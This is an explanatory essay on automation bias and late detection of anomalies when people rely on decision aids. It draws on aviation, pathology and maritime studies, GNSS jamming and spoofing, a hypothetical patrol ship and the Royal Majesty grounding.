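# Automation bias and late detection of anomalies in AI decision aids under jamming, spoofing and deception

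## Automation bias, anomalies and contested conditions

A decision aid processes data and gives a person an alert, a classification or a recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. Pilots, doctors, ships' officers and air-defence crews all use such aids. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output, or on the absence of an alert, without giving due weight to other available evidence. It does little harm while the aid is right, but when the aid is wrong, the person responsible for catching the error may catch it late or never. The danger grows if an adversary is interfering with the sensors on which the aid depends.

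A decision aid can alert the operator to an event, as a warning light does when oil pressure drops. It can also classify what it detects, such as labelling a shadow on a scan as a tumour or an aircraft as hostile, or recommend an action, such as shutting down an engine. Many systems do all three in sequence, but the functions leave the operator very different amounts of work. An operator who receives an alert still has to find out what has happened, while one who receives a recommendation can simply agree.

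### Omission and commission errors

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed this advice, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) defined the term as the omission and commission errors that people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on the cues as a mental shortcut instead of checking the information themselves.

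An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not report it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter plainly disagrees with the flight plan. A commission error means acting on the aid's wrong output despite contradictory evidence, as the pilots who shut down the healthy engine did.

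Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier, ran an experiment that separates the two errors. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes how eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for six others.

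Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives; one person followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Overall, though, the aided group did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the unaided group. Participants guessed that the aid announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, which makes it hard to attribute the errors simply to an inflated opinion of the aid. The participants were students with nothing at risk, and only the omission errors have a control group, because the unaided group received no directives.

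Mosier and Skitka define automation bias as a set of errors, but more recent writers tend to mean the disposition behind the errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The wider sense is more useful because a person can have the tendency for years without making an error if the aid never fails. Bengio and colleagues also find that the bias persists with newer AI tools. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 people doing an AI-assisted annotation task, participants corrected fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

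Automation complacency, a related problem, means monitoring an automated system less often than the situation requires. It concerns where a person looks, whereas automation bias concerns how the person interprets an aid's output. Researchers long treated the two separately, until Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explained both in terms of attention. The distinction is still disputed. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, which would exclude most omission errors from automation bias. In the older and more common usage, automation bias covers both kinds of error, and complacency is one of the habits that produce them.

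### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias that can lead to the same wrong decision. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the operator knows of that evidence and follows the aid anyway.

Their example of weak bias comes from a study by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. Their example of strong bias comes from Rosbach and colleagues, who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and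 then with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved 29 estimates, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, an expert who had been right adopted a wrong answer.

A sceptic may doubt that this is bias. Rosbach's team did not control for the experts' confidence, and a pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and has had good experience with the software seems quite rational in deferring to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well placed when it matches what the system can actually do, so the user's self-confidence is irrelevant. That seems too quick, because they judge the match by whether decisions turn out right, and a reasonable decision to defer can still turn out wrong.

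Their hypothetical loan officer is a better example. The officer tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, but a scoring system marks the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the applicant has an irregular gig-economy income and that the system's data underrepresent such people, but defers because the system is usually accurate. This mistake can be identified before anyone knows the outcome, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt this output and let the system's good general record outweigh it. A navigator who trusts a satellite position in waters known for interference is in much the same situation.

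A trust game experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues also offers some support. Among players who had already judged that their partner was very likely to refuse cooperation, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. A laboratory game is very different from work on a ship's bridge, but the experiment shows people setting aside a judgement they had already formed.

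The distinction matters for remedies as well as blame. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak bias with negligence and strong bias with undue deference. They propose reflection machines and defeaters, design tools meant to make operators pause before accepting an output. Putting contrary evidence in plain view may help an operator who never looked at it, but more of the same evidence may change very little for an operator who looked and overruled it.

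Both kinds require that contrary evidence was accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues count information as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise it as contradictory by making the effort. A reading five menus deep does not count if the task leaves no time to open them. So an operator who follows a wrong output when nothing accessible contradicts it has made an error, but has not shown automation bias. This distinction is important for deception because a thorough deceiver tries to remove the contradictory evidence.

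People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, in which they reject an aid's output when they should follow it, often after seeing the aid make a mistake. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have done better than the person. Any remedy for automation bias can go too far and cause aversion, so a fair test must count the correct outputs that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

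### Anomalies, delay and reliability

An anomaly is a departure from normal that should change what the operator does. It can occur in the world (a boat turns towards the ship), in a sensor (a compass drifts) or in the aid itself (a classifier begins to mislabel fishing boats).

Detection delay is the time from the first observable sign of an anomaly to the moment the operator recognises it. It excludes any time between the fault and the first sign, because a receiver can be wrong for an hour before any instrument shows a discrepancy, and even a vigilant operator could not detect the fault during that hour. A long enough delay becomes a miss. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a participant who looked later saw nothing wrong.

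When a problem exists, an alert from the aid is a hit and the absence of an alert is a miss. An alert when no problem exists is a false alarm. The same terms apply to the operator's performance. A miss by the aid becomes an omission error only if the operator also misses the problem, and a false alarm becomes a commission error only if the operator acts on it despite contrary evidence.

Reliability is the share of occasions on which the aid is right, but a single percentage can mislead. Skitka's aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of the directives it gave were correct, but it handled only 88 of the 100 events properly because the two kinds of failure fell on different events. The percentage is especially misleading when problems are rare. If one contact in a hundred deserves an alert, an aid that never raised one would be 99% reliable but would miss every contact that deserved one. The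 figure also describes performance under the conditions in which the aid was tested, and an adversary tries to change those conditions.

### Contested conditions

Conditions are contested when an adversary tries to deny, corrupt or mislead the sensors, communications or models that a decision depends on. The clearest examples involve global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, which ships and aircraft use to fix their positions. The United Nations agencies for shipping (IMO), aviation and telecommunications have jointly expressed "grave concern" about growing interference with these systems.

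Jamming overpowers a signal so that the receiver loses it, and the operator typically sees the position vanish and alarms come on. Maritime Professional's *Safety Alert* describes an incident in which crews lost their position fixes, the speed inputs to their radar and gyrocompass, and the collision-avoidance functions of the radar display. They navigated with basic radar, a magnetic compass and landmarks until GPS came back about six nautical miles later. A complete loss of signal is usually easy to detect, as the UK Hydrographic Office (2025) points out in its guidance to crews, but jamming can also cause small distortions that are much harder to recognise.

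Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine, so the display appears normal while showing the wrong position. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026), which reproduces an announcement by the Royal Institute of Navigation, describes a wrong position "that looks legitimate". Some false positions are obviously wrong, such as the UK Hydrographic Office's examples of ships that appear to circle an offshore platform or sit on land at an airport. An error of two miles in open water would not stand out in this way.

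The value of checking the raw data depends on the kind of deception. Physical deception uses a decoy or disguise to change the object being observed, while the signals remain genuine. The operator sees a clear, steady contact, and the raw picture may be as convincing as the aid's label. When an adversary has manipulated an AI model's inputs, the picture may look ordinary to a person even though the label is wrong.

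A damaged cable or a software fault can produce the same blank field or wrong position as an attack, and the operator often cannot tell at first which it is. Unlike a malfunction, an adversary can pick the worst moment and can affect several instruments at once that the operator takes to be independent. The Royal Institute of Navigation found that radars, radios, speed logs and ships' clocks often share a dependence on satellite receivers, in many cases unnecessarily. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2025) also passed on reports of interference reaching electronic charts, automatic radar plotting and distress equipment.

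### A patrol ship at night

Suppose a patrol ship is working off a coast after dark. Its decision aid combines the ship's own satellite position, its radar echoes, and the identification broadcasts that other vessels send through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). It uses these to label each contact "merchant", "fishing" or "unidentified", and it may recommend intercepting unidentified contacts.

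AIS equipment combines a radio with a positioning system such as GNSS, as EUSPA's *Resilient Navigation in Demanding Maritime Environments* explains, so each vessel broadcasts the position that its own receiver calculates. Radar measures only distance and bearing from the patrol ship. To compare an echo with a broadcast, the aid has to add that distance and bearing to the patrol ship's satellite position. Call the error in the patrol ship's position *e*₁ and the error in the other vessel's broadcast *e*₂, each with a size and a direction. If the radar itself is accurate, the aid places the echo off by *e*₁ and the broadcast off by *e*₂, and the gap between them on the screen is

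*e*₁ − *e*₂.

The comparison shows only the difference between the two vessels' position errors. A gap could come from an error in either position, and both positions could be wrong even when they match perfectly, because interference may have shifted both alike. The UK Hydrographic Office tells crews to use AIS with extreme caution because, where one ship's satellite position is false, its neighbours' positions probably are too.

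Suppose spoofing gradually shifts the patrol ship's satellite position until it is two miles east of the ship's true position. The echo sounder reads 20 metres where the chart shows 60, and the coastline on the radar is two miles from the coastline on the chart. The UK Hydrographic Office recommends checking both, and neither check relies on another vessel's broadcast. The officer of the watch makes an omission error by skipping both checks because the aid has raised no alert. If the depths first disagreed at 02:10 and the officer realises at 02:35 that the position is false, the detection delay is 25 minutes, regardless of when the spoofing began.

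Before then the aid picks up a coaster that is beyond the reach of the false signal and is broadcasting its true position. The aid places the coaster's echo two miles from its broadcast, fails to match them, labels the echo "unidentified" and recommends interception. The lookout can see a merchant ship with its normal lights on that bearing, and its master would answer the radio with the name in the broadcast. The officer turns to intercept, which is a commission error. The bias behind it is weak if the officer never asked the lookout, and strong if the lookout had reported the merchant ship and the officer preferred the label. The strong case is plausible, since Shaw (2025), in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*, warns that a satellite position drawn precisely on an electronic chart remains compelling to mariners even when they suspect it is wrong.

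The following night, after the interference has ended, the aid correctly labels another echo "unidentified". The officer would be showing algorithm aversion by dismissing this label because the aid was wrong about the coaster.

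## Why people stop checking a decision aid

The officer on the patrol ship who skips the echo sounder has probably compared it with the chart on many earlier nights and found that they agreed. Because each comparison also took attention away from the radar and the radio, the officer easily fell into the habit of skipping it. Nothing corrects that habit until a night when the position is false. Researchers attribute the habit to four causes: experience of a reliable aid, competition for attention, mental shortcuts, and trust in the aid together with a feeling that responsibility lies elsewhere. The causes overlap, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

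### Reliability and competing tasks

The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simulation on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either 88% or 56% for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

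Parasuraman and Manzey report in their 2010 review that participants caught 82% of an automated routine's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. It reflected whether the routine's reliability changed from one block to the next, not simply how good the routine was, since the constant condition included a routine that missed 44% of all malfunctions. Perhaps people form a view of an aid early and stop revising it unless something changes, though detection rates alone cannot show that.

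When monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly every failure, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because their attention was on the steering and the fuel.

Most working aids fail far less often than these routines did. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore ran a version in which the automation failed only once in a session. People who had several tasks missed the failure more often than people who only monitored, and they missed it more often late in the session than early. A single failure is closer to what a navigator faces when a receiver has worked for years. The late misses also suggest that attention declines with time on watch, even before the aid has given anyone a reason to doubt it.

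Skitka's work with Mosier included a group with no aid, which these experiments lack. Undergraduates with an aid missed far more of the unannounced events than those without one. The aid changed where participants looked, but the two groups found the session equally difficult and reported equal effort.

Being busy does not fully explain why people stop checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found automation bias in people with only one task to do. In those cases, people may not check because the aid's output is laborious to verify. Even an operator with a free hour may not cross-check a diagnosis against four separate readings.

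### Shortcuts, trust and shared responsibility

Accepting an aid's output, the mental shortcut in Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias, saves the operator the effort of weighing several readings that may be ambiguous. The output is clear, usually correct, and often available before the operator has worked anything out.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports signs of three routes to a commission error. Some people do not look up all the information they need. Others find the contradictory information and discount it. A few open the right display but do not take in what it shows, which the paper calls "looking-but-not-seeing". Incomplete checking matches the weak automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, and discounting matches their strong bias. Looking without seeing does not fit either category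 very well, because the operator has done the check and would honestly report having done it.

Such an operator may later remember seeing what they expected to see. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. A crew's recollection of what the instruments showed may therefore mislead an investigator.

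The evidence is mixed on whether people check an aid less when it does more of the work. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One only identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, while the other also recommended what to do. Both aids made decisions worse when they were wrong, even though the pilots could feel contradictory cues in the aircraft's motion, and the harm was greater with the aid that gave recommendations. But when Manzey's team compared three aids in a simulated life-support system, ranging from diagnosis alone to carrying out the whole repair, they found about the same degree of automation bias with all three.

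Trust also matters, but believing that an aid is helpful is different from believing that it rarely fails. In Skitka's experiment, participants who believed that following the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). The link between errors and participants' estimates of the aid's reliability is less clear. In her table, participants who reported more wrong directives made fewer errors, but she also states the opposite in the text. The experiment therefore gives firmer support for the importance of believing that the aid is helpful.

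The strongest correlation in that table (0.66) was between agreeing that the aid let participants "off-load responsibility" and following more of its wrong directives. Participants answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been trying to explain their own errors. Still, the correlation suggests that people may treat the aid as a colleague who has taken over part of the job.

A human colleague might help a person catch a decision aid's errors, or might make the problem worse. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone while the rest flew in pairs. Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives, and pairs did no better than people flying alone. If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss only about 10% of them, or 0.6 of the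 six. The second person provided almost none of that protection. The co-pilots were not ideally placed to check the aid, because they also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and only the pilot could press the buttons. But working co-pilots have other duties too, and the result should worry any organisation, including a military chain of command, that relies on a second person to catch the aid's errors.

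Mosier and colleagues tested whether making pilots accountable would counter automation bias and found no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors. This comparison was post hoc, so the difference may only reflect how conscientious those pilots already were.

### The integrated model

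Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review brings these causes together in a single model, with attention at its centre. It runs as follows.

1. The operator approaches a particular aid with some readiness to monitor it less than it needs, which they call "complacency potential". It depends on the aid (how reliable and consistent it is, and how much it does) and on the person's experience and attitude towards technology.
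2. This readiness combines with the circumstances, such as other tasks, workload and the operator's own state, to shift attention. A person inclined to trust an aid may still watch it closely if there is nothing else to do.
3. The operator looks at the underlying readings less often, or looks at them less attentively.
4. The operator's picture of the situation becomes incomplete or out of date.
5. If the aid is right, none of this has any visible effect. If the aid is wrong or silent when it should not be, the operator commits an omission or commission error.

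The outcome then feeds back to the start of the model. Each time an operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they become readier to skip the next one, which psychologists call learned carelessness. When an aid is almost always right, skipped checks almost always have this effect. A failure with consequences makes the operator less ready to skip checks and sends them back to the readings.

Manzey and colleagues found that failures of the aid had stronger effects than good experience with it. They also describe earlier studies by Bahner and colleagues in which participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. The model predicts both findings. The stronger effect of failures seems reassuring, because one bad experience might undo a lot of carelessness.

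But a failure can correct an operator's trust in an aid only if the operator notices it. Suppose an aid is wrong once in every 100 outputs, the operator checks one output in 20, and nothing else exposes the errors. The operator will then find, on average, one error in every 2,000 outputs. An operator who judges the aid by the errors they have found will underestimate its error rate by a factor of 20, and the less they check, the more reliable the aid will seem.

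The model also explains weak bias better than strong bias. A shift of attention explains why an operator never consulted the echo sounder, but it explains less well why another read the depth, saw that it disagreed with the chart, and still believed the satellite position. Manzey and colleagues found that people sometimes discount contradictory information, which suggests that a complete account must include judgement as well as attention.

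### When checking pays

Nobody can check everything, so an unchecked output is not necessarily a lapse. Let *p* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *L* the loss that a check would avert if it is, and *c* the cost of the check, including whatever the operator has to neglect while making it. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an undetected error causes a loss of *L* = 100 and a check uses *c* = 0.5, in the same units. If the aid is wrong once in 100 outputs, the expected loss from not checking one, *p* × *L*, is 1, and the operator should check. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the expected loss is 0.1, and the operator should not. Checking 1,000 outputs would use 500 units and prevent losses of 1,000 with the worse aid, but only 100 with the better one. The operator should check only when *p* is above *c*/*L*, here 0.005.

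Operators described as "complacent" may simply be sampling rationally, giving less attention to an instrument because checking it seldom reveals a fault. This is a serious objection to much of the research. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that missing a failure does not prove complacency, since even an ideal monitor who divides attention among several instruments will sometimes be looking at another instrument when one fails. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that people looked less often than they should have.

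Skitka's data give some evidence about both *c* and *p*. If participants had saved attention by ignoring the gauges, we would expect them to do better elsewhere, most obviously in the continuous task of tracking the target. Yet participants with the aid tracked no better than those without it, who watched the gauges throughout, so *c* seems to have been small. Their estimate of *p* was not small. They thought about 18% of directives were wrong, three times the true figure. On that estimate, checking a directive is worthwhile unless the effort of checking outweighs 18% of the loss from a wrong response.

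A defender of rational sampling can answer that *L* was also close to zero. The students lost nothing by a wrong response, so under the rule, it was not irrational for them to save even a trivial effort. That seems right. Laboratory experiments can show that people fall short of the task they were given, but this is not quite evidence that they are irrational.

The 1993 experiment is harder to explain with the simple rule. The two constant routines were, on average, about as reliable as the alternating one, so the average *p* was also about the same, but detection differed by 49 percentage points. Explaining a gap that large would require a richer version of the rule, in which people check more because a change in the aid makes them unsure of *p*.

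The main practical difficulty with the rational defence is that an operator needs a value of *p* to apply the rule and seldom has a good one. With the numbers above, someone who knew nothing else about the aid would have to check about 600 outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that *p* was below 0.005. A manufacturer's test record can replace personal experience only while conditions resemble those of the test. The navigator needs to know the chance that the position is wrong at the current place and time, and that chance may have risen from 0.001 to 0.01 since yesterday with no change on the display. It would then be a mistake to keep skipping checks, even though skipping them was sensible yesterday.

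Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make the more basic objection that complacency is a folk label, an everyday word that only appears to explain what happened. For example, an investigator concludes that the crew missed a fault because they were complacent, but the only evidence of their complacency is that they missed the fault. This reasoning is circular, so no finding could count against the explanation.

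The best way to study checking is to measure it separately from its outcome. The life-support simulation that Manzey's team used makes this possible. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. Verifying most diagnoses takes two to four specific readings, so the researchers can see which of these a person opened before accepting a diagnosis. In the studies by Bahner and colleagues, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who did had generally not been verifying the aid's diagnoses properly. Only a minority of those who opened every necessary reading made the error.

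That answers the charge of circularity for experiments that record where people look. But Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still seems fair for the many accident reports that infer complacency from the accident alone.

### How unreliable an aid can be and still help

An operator who relies too much on a good aid can still do better than one with no aid. But an aid can be wrong so often that people would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled studies of imperfect diagnostic aids to estimate the reliability below which this happens. They fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to its benefit or harm to performance, and the benefit reached zero at a reliability of about 70%.

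The 70% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%. It is also an average over very different tasks. An aid that is right 65% of the time may be valuable to someone who would otherwise be guessing, and useless to an expert who is right 90% of the time. So 70% is better treated as a warning about poor aids than as a standard for approving them.

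On the 88 events that the aid handled properly in Skitka's study, participants with the aid gave 83.0 correct responses and those without it gave 71.9, a gain of about 11. Subtracting these figures from the overall scores leaves 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without it on the 12 events that the aid mishandled, a loss of about 6. By this rough comparison, the aid added 0.13 correct responses per event it handled properly and removed 0.52 per event it mishandled, so the two effects would cancel out if it mishandled roughly one event in five.

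That puts the break-even point at 80% reliability, which is probably too high. She scored the 12 events more leniently than the rest, which makes the group without the aid look better. The calculation also assumes that people would follow a worse aid just as readily. If they followed it less, the aid would do less harm, and the break-even point would fall towards Wickens and Dixon's figure.

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but may keep depending on it below a reliability of about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. The paper also gives this threshold as a *d*′ of 1.35. In signal detection theory, *d*′ measures how well a detector separates events from non-events, with zero meaning no better than chance. An aid that catches 75% of events and raises false alarms on 25% of non-events has a *d*′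 of 1.35.

People can also rely too little on a good aid. Those who use an aid more reliable than themselves do better than they would alone, but often worse than if they followed it every time. People who keep overriding a good aid misjudge when to rely on it, as do people who keep following a bad one.

### Time pressure and workload

The checking rule suggests that people should check less when they are short of time, because the time for each check is then harder to spare. Wickens and Dixon's pooled results are consistent with that. The aid's reliability affected performance more under high workload, as it would if busy people relied on the aid to save attention for other tasks.

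Direct tests of time pressure have had conflicting results, however. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and colleagues in which people depended more on automation when time was short, and work by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended on it less. One possible reason is that consulting an aid also takes time. If operators can judge the scene at a glance but have to read and interpret the aid's advice, a tight deadline may make them less likely to use it.

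Rosbach's own experiment is useful because it tested practising specialists with a working AI model. The 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with AI assistance. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many of those came from collections it had not been trained on. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

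Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown. In each condition, the experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases, about 7%. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but the errors varied so much that a gap this large between two sets of 19 could easily be chance.

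There is better evidence that time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. The researchers measured how far each estimate moved from the expert's first answer towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete adoption). An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI give 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase. This could do harm because the experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, though not as far.

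Experts relied on the AI somewhat less if they had more experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Greater confidence while using the AI was associated with more reliance on it. The experts were on average more confident with the AI than without it, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they should check its answer.

The AI also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. So the experts had good reason to use it, even when they were in a hurry. A countdown on a screen is a poor imitation of a pathologist's backlog, and a worse one of a ship's bridge, where an officer who spends longer on one contact has less time for all the others.

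## How reduced checking delays the detection of an anomaly

On the patrol ship, the depths first disagreed with the chart at 02:10, and the officer realised at 02:35 that the satellite position was false. Suppose the officer first looked at the echo sounder at 02:20 and saw that it was working, but did not register the depth. At 02:27 the officer looked again, noticed that the water was too shallow, and blamed the sounder. At 02:35 the officer found the radar coastline two miles out, and only then blamed the satellite position. The ship turned away at 02:37.

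Those 27 minutes contain five stages: a sign appears, and the operator checks the source that shows it, notices the sign, attributes it to the right cause, and acts. Detection delay ends when the operator attributes the sign correctly, so it excludes the last two minutes.

Reliance on an aid can add time at every stage. The effect on sampling and noticing is the easiest to calculate. If the officer looks at the sounder every *T* minutes, and each look has a probability *q* of registering the discrepancy, the average time from the first sign to noticing it is

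*T* × (1/*q* − ½).

A sign that begins at a random moment is present, on average, for half the interval between looks before the officer next looks. An officer who looks every 2 minutes and always notices the sign will take 1 minute on average to detect it. Looking every 10 minutes raises the average to 5 minutes, and having only a 50% chance of noticing the sign at each look raises it to 15.

The officer then has to decide which instrument is wrong. Someone who has relied on the satellite position for years will tend to blame the sounder and may spend several minutes testing it. An officer who has not fixed a position by hand for some time may also take longer to act. Reliance can even lead an officer who expects no trouble to leave the sounder switched off, which removes one sign of the problem.

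Detecting an anomaly too late to act on it has the same effect as missing it. A ship doing 12 knots towards a shoal four nautical miles away will reach it in 20 minutes. If the officer recognises the false position only after 19 minutes, the ship may no longer have room to turn.

### How many looks it takes

One odd reading rarely proves that a system has failed, since charts contain errors and sounders pick up false echoes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to add the readings up. Suppose a discrepant reading is three times likelier if the satellite position is faulty than if it is sound. Each independent reading of this kind then triples the odds of a fault, so after *n* of them

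odds of a fault = starting odds × 3ⁿ.

An officer who initially puts the chance of a fault at 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. If each reading triples the odds, six readings bring them to 729 to 999, a probability of 42%, and a seventh brings them to 2,187 to 999, or 69%. An officer who has heard about interference nearby might start at 1 in 20, or odds of 1 to 19. Three readings would then bring the odds to 27 to 19, or 59%.

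| Starting probability of a fault | Looks needed to pass one half | At one look every 2 minutes | At one look every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 14 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 3 | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |

An officer who trusts the position is likely to start with a lower probability that it is wrong and also to check it less often, which together can increase the detection time from 6 minutes to 70. With 20 minutes to the shoal, checking often matters more than being suspicious. An unsuspicious officer who checks every 2 minutes detects the anomaly in 14 minutes, while a suspicious one who checks every 10 minutes would need 30.

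The times assume that the first look comes one full interval after the sign appears and that the officer weighs each reading correctly. They also assume that every look shows a discrepancy, which is optimistic. Suppose a faulty position produces a discrepancy on 60% of looks and a sound one on 20%. A discrepant reading still triples the odds of a fault, but a normal one now halves them. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the officer would need more than 18 looks on average, or over three hours at one look every 10 minutes.

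A threshold of one half is also higher than a decision to check requires. Under the earlier rule for when to check, with the same figures, a thorough check is worthwhile once the probability of an error passes 0.005. Two discrepant readings raise that probability from 0.001 to about 0.009, so the officer should take an independent fix after the second reading, long before believing that the position is probably wrong.

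The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the readings are independent. If the sounder has a fault of its own, looking at it seven times gives little more information than looking once. Suppose the first discrepant reading triples the odds, but each later one multiplies them by only 1.2 because it partly repeats the first. The officer who started at 1 in 1,000 then needs 33 looks instead of seven, which takes five and a half hours at one look every 10 minutes. If the later readings are pure repeats, further looks don't raise the probability, which stays at about 0.3%.

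Repeated checks can also give false reassurance. Two displays that take their position from the same receiver will agree even when that position is wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that it is right. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied on such agreement for a day and a half.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. At about 22:25 the next evening, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran onto a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a GPS antenna cable that had come away from its connection. There was no sign of an attack. The cable lay unprotected on the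 roof of the bridge, where someone may have tripped over it, but the investigators could not establish why it came loose.

The GPS signal first failed at 12:52, less than an hour after departure. It came back briefly at 13:09 and was gone for good by 13:12. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its heading, its speed and its last known position. The estimate did not account for wind or current, which slowly pushed the ship to the west-southwest.

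The receiver, not the autopilot, fell back to estimated positions, and Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) give the same account in their causal analysis of the accident. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that marker. The autopilot therefore kept steering by the estimated positions as if they had come from satellites, and the map on the main console looked the same as before.

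The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound. The hourly fixes that the officers plotted on the paper chart were no better as a check, because they came from the same receiver. The master, who visited the bridge regularly, compared the plotted fixes with the electronic map and found that they matched.

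The receiver had given a correct warning from the start. When it changed mode, it chirped for one second and then displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR", indicating that it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. The letters were small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. Still, watchkeepers read positions from it for 32 hourly entries in the ship's speed record, from 15:00 on the first day to 22:00 on the second. The watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them.

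Earlier signal failures may help explain this. They had usually set off the loud alarm and made the map jump about, so the officers probably took silence and a steady map to mean all was well. The NTSB calls this "primary/backup inversion", Wiener and Curry's (1980) term for habitually relying on a backup warning instead of the indicator it is supposed to back up.

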